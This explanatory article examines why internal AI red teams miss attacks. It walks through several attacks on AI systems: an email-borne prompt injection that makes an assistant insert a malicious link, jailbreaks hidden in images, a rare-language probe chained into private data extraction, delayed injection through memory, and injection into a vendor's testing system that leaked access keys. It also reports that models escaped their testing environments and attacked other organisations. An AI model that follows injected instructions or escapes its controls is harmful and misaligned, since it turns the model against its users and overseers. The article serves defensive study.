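# Why internal red teams of AI systems miss attacks: the range of threats, the insider's view and missing expertise

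## What does an internal AI red team do?

A red team is a group of people who attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. An internal red team works for the organisation that builds or deploys the system. Its counterpart, the blue team, defends the system and fixes the weaknesses the red team finds. Armies and computer security departments had red teams long before AI companies did. Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018 and has since published a fairly full account of how the team works.

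### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red team" goes back to the Prussian army, according to the history in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). In 1812 the army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers to challenge assumptions and argue the contrary case. All of these practices tested plans or the thinking behind them. The British military still uses the term this way. The UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook*, which the Ministry of Defence produced, defines red teaming as "rigorously analysing and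 challenging an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas, and assumptions".

Computer security borrowed the term "red team" and used it more narrowly. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using independent evaluators to test classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. These groups attacked existing systems and listed the weaknesses to fix. They still defined attacks broadly, which could include walking into a building or tricking an employee over the phone.

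AI companies narrowed the job again. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised a workshop on AI testing that it held in December 2024 with people from government, academia and industry. It reported that many people think of an AI red team as a group that tries to "break" a language model by prompting it repeatedly until it produces something unwanted. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, CSET reports that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to red teaming in computer security.

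Majumdar and colleagues prefer the older meaning, and think a company that tests only what it has already built misses the point of red teaming. They want red teams to start work when someone proposes an AI product, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue at every stage until the product is retired. They argue from history and security practice rather than from an experiment, but the argument is persuasive. For example, a team that receives a finished assistant for reading email can count how often hostile messages fool it, but a team involved from the start could have asked whether the assistant should ever act on text from strangers.

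### One attack, taken apart

Before attacking anything, a red team needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which weakness they would use. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft's AI Red Team (2025), sets out the team's scheme and illustrates it with an email assistant that summarises a user's messages. A scammer sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the assistant reads the email to summarise it, it treats the hidden text as a command and puts a malicious link in the summary.

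| Part of the scheme | What it covers | In the email attack |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole product under test, including everything around the model | The assistant and its access to the mailbox |
| Actor | The person whom the red team imitates | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method at each stage, and the steps that reproduce it | Reaching the model through ordinary email; hiding instructions in the text |
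| Weakness | The fault that makes the attack possible | Language models often fail to tell instructions from the material they process |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data, or malware on the user's computer |

The team works through this scheme from the bottom up, first picking a harm that would matter in the real world and then looking for ways to cause it. Starting with clever tricks is less likely to turn up anything useful. The actor need not be malicious. In one operation, the team played a user in distress and watched how a chatbot answered. In another, it asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, ran each request fifty times, and labelled the genders by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches an innocent user than when it reaches someone who worked to extract it.

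The scammer's hidden text is a *prompt injection*, which means instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads, meant to turn it against its user or operator. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids. For example, the mailbox's owner might talk the email assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter that it normally refuses to write. An *AI agent* is a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, which can make an attack more harmful. An assistant that only summarises can display a bad link, but the user still has to click on it. An agent that can also send mail might forward the whole mailbox to the scammer while the user is away.

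The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve their aim. If the red team sends 200 hostile emails and the link turns up in 30 summaries, the rate is 15%. But a real scammer can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent 15% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A tester could honestly report either number for the same assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, charts developers' own figures for how often prompt injection succeeds within ten attempts. The rates fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but were still fairly high at the end.

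### Benchmarks and penetration tests

Red teaming is different from benchmarking, though people often confuse them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models in the same way so that they can compare the scores. It can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of and written down. A red team can explore new harms as its members think of them. For example, when Microsoft's team wondered what criminals might do with more persuasive models, its members jailbroke one, connected it to speech software and produced a working prototype of an automated telephone scammer. However, red teaming takes a great deal of human labour, and its findings are hard to compare from one model to the next.

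A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find vulnerabilities. Red teaming in computer security overlaps with penetration testing but also tests whether the defenders, known as the blue team, notice the attack. Microsoft's *Explore attack simulation and penetration testing* describes much of the company's simulated attacking as a test of how fast staff detect an intruder after a break-in and whether they can get the intruder out. According to Microsoft's *Assurance monitoring and testing*, the red teams for its cloud and office services attack the live systems without warning the engineers and tell the blue team everything afterwards.

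A person typing prompts into an unreleased model tests none of this, since nobody is watching for an attack. Partly for this reason, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes that AI red teams adopt more of the older discipline's practices, including imitating realistic adversaries and setting formal rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what a team may attack and how.

### What insiders do better

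The case for keeping this work in-house is strong, partly because an internal team can attack a product before any customer has it. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, told Ray for *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024) that the aim is to look at all the risks of a system before it reaches a customer.

Internal red teams also have better access to the model. According to the survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), crowdsourced testers typically had limited time and could reach the model only through an API, the interface through which outside software sends it requests. Selected experts sometimes received a version without its safety guardrails. A tester who can compare the guarded and unguarded versions learns whether a refusal comes from the guardrails or from a lack of knowledge. Insiders can ask a colleague for the unguarded version, while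 outsiders who request access may not get a reply. When Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) were preparing the experiments in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, they asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, heard nothing, and did not test them.

Internal red teams can also have full access to a system without the company revealing anything to outsiders. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and a description of how they look for vulnerabilities would help attackers. CSET considers both reasons for secrecy understandable. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how good the test was, and participants from every background at CSET's workshop wanted more openness.

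Microsoft's red team finds problems but leaves the fixes to product teams. Because they all work for the same company, they can repeat this process many times. While developing its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft alternated rounds of attack and repair across a wide variety of harms. In another case, the red team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component through which a malicious file could reach internal resources. The product's engineers updated the component and cut it off from the network. A team that tested only the AI model would have missed this fault because it had nothing to do with the model.

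Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. In 2025 alone it carried out more than 100 operations, one and a half times as much testing as the year before, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company put nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products through pre-release review. The operation and review counts aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and one operation may cover several products. Still, the red team probably attacks only a minority of what Microsoft releases, and the company directs it to what is new or high-impact.

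### Why a clean report does not mean a safe system

If the red team attacks the email assistant and finds nothing, the assistant may still have weaknesses. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Its results describe one version of a system under particular conditions.

A test in which every attack fails can be weak evidence that a system is safe. If 300 hostile emails all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, because at that rate a run of 300 failures would happen about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A scammer who sent a million such emails could then expect ten thousand successes. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the scammer's emails resemble the red team's. The 300 failures are almost no evidence about kinds of attack the team never tried. They don't measure coverage, the share of the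 possible ways to attack a system that a test has tried, and nobody has a list of all the possible ways.

Bengio and colleagues, reviewing the research, also find that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources. Results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. In the email example, testing an assistant that can only summarise emails doesn't show what happens once it can send them. CSET observes that a company organising an exercise predicts which harms its model might cause, and that this prediction determines whom it recruits and what it asks them to try.

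Researchers have measured the effect of instructions more directly than any other. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They then took the instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the 45 versions to one AI attacker. It made 22,500 attacks on five models, and only the instructions varied between tests of the same model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). On one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions covered physical harm in general and 5.3% when they specified a particular poison.

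In these tests, machines attacked machines, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. The figures for examples and definitions are also weaker evidence, because both features came bundled with the five original texts and something else in those texts may be responsible. The most important comparison does not depend on those figures. Switching the area of harm in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while switching to a different model changed them by about 1.31. A low score may therefore depend nearly as much on what the team was looking for as on the model it was testing, and Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

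What an internal team finds therefore depends heavily on which attacks it thinks to try, and there are three reasons to expect it to miss some. Attackers are numerous and varied, and they keep changing their deceptions. The team's members see the product much as its builders do, and the same employer pays both groups. The work also requires more knowledge of particular sciences, languages and places than one group is likely to have. Microsoft acknowledged this last point in July 2026, when it announced support for outside researchers in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. It wrote that many of the most dangerous failures take expertise that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

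## How many kinds of attacker must one team cover?

The scammer who hid instructions in an email is only one of the people who might attack an email assistant. A spy might spend months trying to get into a single official's mailbox. A teenager might want a funny screenshot, and a rival company might want to copy the underlying model. Each would use different methods, so a red team with a few weeks before a release has to choose which attackers to imitate.

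### How attackers differ

| Dimension | One attacker | Another attacker | What it changes in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Wants data to sell | Wants to embarrass the company | What counts as a success |
| Skill | Copies a jailbreak from a forum | Writes new attack software | How elaborate the attacks must be |
| Money | Has one free account | Buys thousands of accounts | How many attempts to allow |
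| Patience | Gives up after an hour | Comes back for months | Whether to test across many sessions |
| Access | Can only send the user an email | Has the user's password | Where the attack starts |
| Language | Writes in English | Writes in a language the safety training barely covered | Who can judge the output |
| Target | Anyone who clicks | One named official | How much the attacker knows about the victim |

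Even if each row allowed only these two values, there would be 128 kinds of attacker (2⁷). Some combinations are unlikely, such as a rich attacker who gives up after an hour, but a team that imitated ten of the 128 would still leave most of the plausible ones untested.

The table also leaves out ordinary users who mean no harm, and they far outnumber attackers. If a product handles ten million conversations a day, a fault that appears once in a million conversations will appear about ten times a day without anyone trying to cause it. The harm depends on what people use the product for. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a model that helps with creative writing to the same model summarising patient records. An invented detail does no damage in a short story, but a doctor might act on one in a medical record. A team that only imitates criminals is unlikely to find this fault, because a criminal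 has little reason to cause it.

### Attackers whom the companies have caught

AI companies now publish a good deal of *threat intelligence*, the security term for information about what real attackers do. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state spies, criminals, spyware sellers, propaganda institutions and lone activists. Two members of one espionage group were undergraduates at a Chinese university. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages and changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access keys, went after 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them.

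OpenAI has found a similar spread, and the cases in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) run from romance scams to covert influence campaigns. In August the company banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used fake romances, fake investments and fake police, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. The Russians had set up a fake research centre and recruited staff in Latin America. According to OpenAI, these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so some of the people who do an attacker's work are acting in good faith.

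Attackers also include businesses. Google (2026) reported in February that private companies around the world frequently tried to extract its models, or copy their abilities by collecting their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has made similar accusations against Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek.

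Most of these attackers used an AI model as a tool against somebody else. A red team treats them as customers asking for help they shouldn't get, and tests whether the model refuses. Other attackers target the AI system itself, so the team has to test whether they can turn it against its owner. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortion operation that used to break into hotel-booking and financial platforms. The operation then planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which handed over the vendor's access keys. Afterwards, the operation attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was an unreleased Claude model, which it never reached. A threat model written for an AI vendor a year earlier would probably not have included criminals who broke into hotel-booking platforms.

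Anthropic thinks that sorting attackers by skill, and expecting elaborate attacks only from governments, no longer works. The lone activist, the criminals and a group of suspected Russian spies all ran the kind of campaign against many victims that used to require a team of skilled operators. In a separate study of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates the riskiest people from the rest, and that the difference now lies in how they organise the model's work. It expects the main sign of danger to become the software that attackers build around a model so that it can carry out one stage of an attack after another.

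In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also described attackers moving from simple prompting to teams of AI agents. According to Kidwai's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026), the attacker supplies a target and an objective, and a planning agent divides the work among the others. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case earlier in the year in which attackers with AI agents broke into a cloud system and then planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

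A red team has fewer methods to learn than the variety of attackers suggests, which could make its job easier. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, and several used the same free attack software or versions of it. However, more people can now use those methods, including against targets that were once not worth the effort. The team still has to work out what each attacker would want from its product.

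### What the companies cannot see

The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they are not typical misuse. The cases also involve only people the company caught, and those it missed may work differently. Each company also has an interest in publishing its cases, since most describe operations it stopped.

A company also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned a mass break-in using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The analysts were highly confident from the style of the attack code that an AI model had helped find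 and exploit the flaw, but they did not think it was Google's own model, Gemini. Anthropic can watch someone prepare an influence campaign on Claude, but once the campaign goes live, it has to rely on outside researchers and data from other platforms to follow it. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without an account with any AI company.

Even when a company can see an attacker's activity, it may look innocent. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. Threat reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of attacker exists, but not of how common it is. A red team shouldn't conclude much if a kind of attacker never appears in them.

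### More tools, more ways in

The number of possible attacks also depends on the product. A chatbot that only reads typed messages has one input to attack. An email assistant might read typed messages, incoming mail, attachments, images and web pages. If it can also send emails, delete them, make payments and make bookings, those five inputs and four actions form 20 pairs in which a hostile input could cause a harmful action, and each new action adds five more pairs.

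Safety training that works well on text can fail on new kinds of input. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the team put the instructions inside an image. Had the team tested only typed requests, it would have thought the model fairly safe.

Attackers can also combine routes. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe another operation in which the team discovered a system's internal functions by writing prompts in a language that is rare in AI training data. The team then used hidden instructions to make the system write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract private user data. Testing each step separately would not have revealed the theft. With 20 pairs of input and action, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three (20³). Most make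 no sense, but someone still has to identify the ones that do.

Memory allows an attack to unfold over several sessions. If the email assistant keeps notes between sessions, a message it reads on Monday could leave an instruction in those notes that takes effect on Friday, when the user asks about something else. Testers often clear the memory before each attempt to keep the attempts comparable, but this prevents them from finding such attacks.

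Attackers also target the software around a model. Anthropic saw several attackers use prompt injection on services that other companies had built on AI models. They were trying to get the access keys held in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different models. Google's analysts describe a group called TeamPCP that tampered with software components that AI products depend on, then tried to move into victims' wider networks.

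A more capable model can open new routes of attack even when nothing else in the product changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones cannot, so an attacker can hide instructions in such text. When they tested the Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions more closely, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. A company that switches to a more capable model can't assume that its earlier tests still apply.

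### One category of harm

A test that Scale AI, which red-teams models for AI developers, businesses and public bodies, published in November 2026 shows how much work a single category takes. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) lists eight things that an attacker might want to do, such as scouting a network or stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. People wrote 1,849 prompts for the test, an average of fewer than 12 for each of the 160 combinations. Scale put the prompts to six models in September, which would make about 11,000 answers. Another AI model judged the answers and recorded a violation when one served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

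The worst model, an open-weight one, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (roughly 810). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. This gap matters because an attacker can choose the open model. The scores under 1% are harder to interpret, because they still allow up to 18 violations per model and depend on the judge. If the judge mislabelled one answer in a hundred, its errors would be as large as the scores.

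Each prompt was also a single message. Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, and they recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. Single messages test neither, so the published rates cover the part of cyber misuse that is easiest to test.

Judging the answers also takes skill. The same scan for weak points can help a company protect its network or help a criminal break in, and most people who ask about security are developers, students or defenders. Scale therefore gives each conversation two scores. Graders first rate the request without seeing the answer, because a harmless answer makes a request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Providing a working scanner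 is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. To test for this, the team writes four versions of a request on the same topic and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

Cyber operations are one of seven areas of harm in Anthropic's threat report. If the other six also needed 160 combinations each, the total would be 1,120, not counting tests that use a second language, an image or a longer conversation.

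### The chance that everyone misses

Suppose a product has a weakness and each tester has a probability *p* of finding it in the time available. If *n* testers search independently, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. In the last column, the testers' training overlaps so much that ten of them are only as likely to find the weakness as three independent testers.

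| Chance that one tester finds the weakness | Chance that ten independent testers all miss it | Chance if the ten count as three |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 34% |
| 5% | 60% | 86% |
| 1% | 90% | 97% |

Ten independent testers will almost certainly find an obvious weakness, but they will probably miss a rare one. If the company adds one specialist who has an even chance of finding the rarest weakness, the chance that everyone misses it falls from 90% to 45%. The company would need to hire another 69 people like the first ten to get the same result.

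If testers don't search independently, a team may miss more or fewer weaknesses than the table shows. In the middle row, each tester finds 5% of such weaknesses and the team misses 60%. Suppose instead that the testers' shared training covers only a tenth of the kinds of weakness that matter, and that each tester has a 50% chance of finding a weakness the training covers and no chance of finding any other. Each tester still finds 5% on average, but the team misses 90%, and hiring a hundred more people with the same training would hardly change that. Counting ten people as three is too generous to such a team, because it implies that enough recruits would eventually find everything. If the ten testers instead split the kinds of weakness among themselves, so that each had a 50% chance of finding a weakness within a different tenth, each would still find 5% but the team would miss only 50%.

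A company can check whether its red team would benefit from more people with similar skills by having the current members search separately before they compare notes. If they all find the same few weaknesses, adding similar people will not help much. The comparison only works for hard-to-find weaknesses, since everyone finds the easy ones.

Attackers outnumber testers, so they can find a weakness the testers missed without being more skilled. If each of 800 independent attackers has a 1% chance of finding the weakness, the chance that they all miss it is only about three in ten thousand. One discovery may be enough for all of them, because handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note.

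### New people or more hours

A company could also try to raise *p* by giving the same testers more time. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each weakness they report, provide some evidence on this. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell quickly, so each person could expect to find only a limited number there. Researchers had good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remained. Maillart and colleagues concluded that a company should attract as many researchers as possible, because each brings different skills and ways of thinking.

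This supports adding people over adding hours, but it is not conclusive for AI red teams. The study covered conventional software, and the bounty hunters chose when to stop. Some probably left because rivals had already claimed the easy rewards, which would not deter a salaried tester. An internal team might therefore keep finding flaws for longer than a bounty hunter.

Bounties also attract people a company would not want to pay. Anthropic describes a criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who had broken into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have also collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them.

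### Ranking the threats

A red team could reply that it does not need to cover everything. It can rank threats by multiplying each one's estimated likelihood by the damage it would do, then work down the list. Microsoft's team does something similar when it starts from harms that would matter in the real world, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest sensible ways to shorten the list. For example, there is no point in attacking a small model with encoded text if it can't read it. They also advise trying simple attacks first, because real attackers do. They cite a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that had apparently evaded an AI phishing detector and found that the pages' makers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

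The reply is mostly right, because no team can give equal attention to a thousand combinations, and one that tries will spend most of its time on attacks nobody would bother with. But ranking can go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook.

If a product faces a thousand independent threats, each with a one in a thousand chance of happening this year, the chance that at least one happens is about 63%. A team that ignores every threat that is unlikely on its own will therefore probably miss one that happens.

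The estimates also go out of date. Attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month a year earlier, according to Kidwai. A ranking from 2025 might reasonably have put a lone activist near the bottom, assuming that one person could not break into 14 organisations.

Attackers also react to defences, so defending against the threats at the top of a list makes the ones below more attractive. Anthropic describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that asked Claude to name real people as militants. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The suspected Russian spies automated this kind of adjustment, using AI agents that checked whether security products had detected their malware and rebuilt it until none did.

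A team can guard against some of this by spending part of its time, perhaps a fifth, on threats picked at random from the lower part of the list. If testing these reveals serious weaknesses about as often as testing the threats at the top, the ranking is wrong and the team should redo it. This does not help with threats that nobody on the team thought to list.

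## How does working inside the organisation limit the test?

A red team may think of the right attack but never be able to try it, because its employer decides when testing starts, how long it lasts and what is off limits. Or the team may carry out the attack successfully and find that nobody wants to hear about it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about such problems for *Organization Matters*, a study of how organisations shape the red teaming of generative AI.

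### Seventeen interviews

Ren and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recommend others. Everyone they chose had dealt directly with harmful content from AI models. The participants' average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and only two were women.

| Role | Participants | People in the red team |
|---|---|---|
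| Internal red teamer | 5 | 8, 8, 10, 15 and 50 |
| Internal engineer who also does red teaming | 3 | 4, 10 and 20–30 |
| Product manager responsible for red teaming | 1 | Not given |
| Tester at an outsourcing firm | 2 | 6; the other varies by project |
| University researcher | 5 | 7 to 10, where given |
| External expert on risk | 1 | 10 |

The first two interviews served to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers labelled passages in the transcripts by what they described and discussed their disagreements. They sorted the resulting 266 labels into 31 categories and looked for themes across them.

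Interviews like these can reveal how a test goes wrong, but 17 are too few to show how often. People tend to recommend colleagues like themselves, which may have narrowed the sample. Only nine of the participants were insiders, and Chinese content rules shaped some of their work. Ren and colleagues also did not measure how many weaknesses the teams missed, so the study does not establish how many attacks get through because of the problems it describes.

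### Testing at the end

Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, repairs can be expensive. Engineers can add a word to a filter in an afternoon, but fixing a fault in the basic design may take months, and managers may already have promised a launch date. As a result, the people who would have to pay for the repair put pressure on those who found the fault, which Ren and colleagues call *organisational resistance*.

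One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should "let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into the back end of weather-forecasting software, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and generated false reports of disasters. Managers liked the reports at first, thinking they might make good publicity on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's design, and the defenders could not fix it.

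Both men worked for outsourcing firms, so hiring outsiders doesn't by itself solve this problem. Whoever commissions the test can pressure the testers, and a contractor may want the next contract. The weather team did find the attack, a serious flaw, but users would be no safer if the company left it unfixed.

The insiders described milder friction. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said early results were not good enough for release on Apple's App Store, which put everyone under pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

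In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the American company OpenAI had also cut its testing time, giving testers only days to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said the tests had become less thorough, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless".

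Cutting testing time from six months to one week could make a red team much more likely to miss a weakness. Suppose ten testers work independently at a steady rate, and each has a 30% chance of finding a particular weakness in six months. The chance that they all miss it is about 3%, but it rises to about 87% if they have only one week. The real increase may be smaller, because a company can add testers or give them better tools, and because testers learn from testing earlier models.

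Outside exercises are often short as well. The instructions that Feffer and colleagues reviewed gave human testers between 30 minutes and two weeks. Some also capped the length of a message, in one case at 30 words, or gave no points to attacks that took too many turns. Such caps appeared mainly in competitions and crowdwork, so an employee with one week may still get further than a crowdworker with half an hour.

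Executives can also put deadlines ahead of warnings about testing. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees may not have been red teamers, and they were worried about dangerous tests rather than missed attacks. But a red team that asked those executives for more time would face the same deadline.

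Red teams and their critics both want earlier testing, but they have different stages in mind. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, said in Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that the most important thing is to test models and agents before they reach the real world. Ren et al. and Majumdar et al. want red teamers to start before developers have settled the design, when a serious finding would be much easier to act on. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events, also raises the timing of tests as a question for the field.

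### Testing to a list

A test can become narrower when its main purpose is to satisfy a regulator. One participant worked at a social media company whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues divided a list of keywords among themselves, and their discussions never went beyond the list. The external expert, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them.

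A keyword test is cheap, easy to check and good at finding what is on the list. But a model's output can contain an insult to an ethnic group or an explanation of a fraud without including any banned words. Output can also fail the test because it quotes a banned word to condemn it. A company that follows the rule and passes the test may therefore not have made its users any safer.

Ren and colleagues call this pattern *organisational mediocracy*, in which a company removes the worst harms and stops there. A red teamer at an e-commerce company said her employer put shareholders first because violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. She said the company didn't want to be the least compliant, but would "aim to be the second least".

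Not every employer behaved this way. One company testing an AI system for psychological therapy arranged for human counsellors to see test users who showed signs of distress. Keyword lists may also be more common in China, where government agencies help to compile them, but a company anywhere can treat its own list of forbidden topics as a complete list of harms. Majumdar and colleagues report a wider concern that AI red teaming is sometimes more of a performance than a way to reduce risk, because the field hasn't agreed on what a test should cover or how to judge it.

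### Looking where the builders look

One participant said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". For example, if the builders of an email assistant trained it to ignore hidden instructions in the body of a message, colleagues who know this may spend their time writing cleverer instructions for the body and never think of hiding them in attachments.

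This remark is weak evidence, though, because it came from a university researcher and nobody tested it. Inside knowledge also helps attackers. Another researcher in the study ran algorithms that search for successful prompts using the model's internal workings, which an outsider with only a chat window can't see. A company could find out which effect is stronger by telling only half of its red team how developers trained the model and comparing what the two halves find.

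Managers can also steer a team too far from known attacks. The external expert said that his manager told the team to use its imagination, because the engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. The engineers might not have done so, and real attackers often begin with known methods. Ren and colleagues add that defenders who see a list of risks in advance strengthen the system against those risks. The system then does better on the test but may be no safer against other risks.

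In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs. This saves time, but it gives them a reason to prefer faults that are easy to repair. Microsoft's red team avoids this incentive because it leaves repairs to the product's engineers.

The red teams also knew little about their products' users. When asked whom they were protecting, participants gave vague answers. One said teenagers, and another said only the customers of the company's own platform. Bringing in specialists didn't always help. Psychologists advised the makers of the therapy system, which used standard psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them, and the company shortened them. The psychologists understood therapy but not how people behave with a chatbot. One outsourcing firm instead put unusually aggressive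 users on its red team.

Automated tools might help, because software doesn't share a team's habits. Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which participants described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to write many versions of a single piece of false information so he could flood a model with them. Another participant thought specialists would still have to supply the first examples for an automated tool in each new field. The complaints about accuracy may be out of date, because AI models have improved a great deal since the study came out in November 2025.

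### Small teams and disturbing work

On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern is in a poor position to insist that a senior engineer's design is unsafe, and may soon need a job reference. According to Ren and colleagues, smaller companies also gave most of their computing power to improving their models, which left less for testing.

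Other companies staff their teams very differently. The head of Microsoft's AI red team wrote in SC Media in April 2025 that its members spoke 17 languages and included military veterans, people who had been in prison, and experts on bioweapons and social psychology. Such a team probably has more influence than four interns, though the article also promoted Microsoft.

The work can drive people away. The red teamer at the e-commerce company said that men at first did most of the checking of AI-generated pornography. Some of them left or moved to other tasks, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said, "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health."

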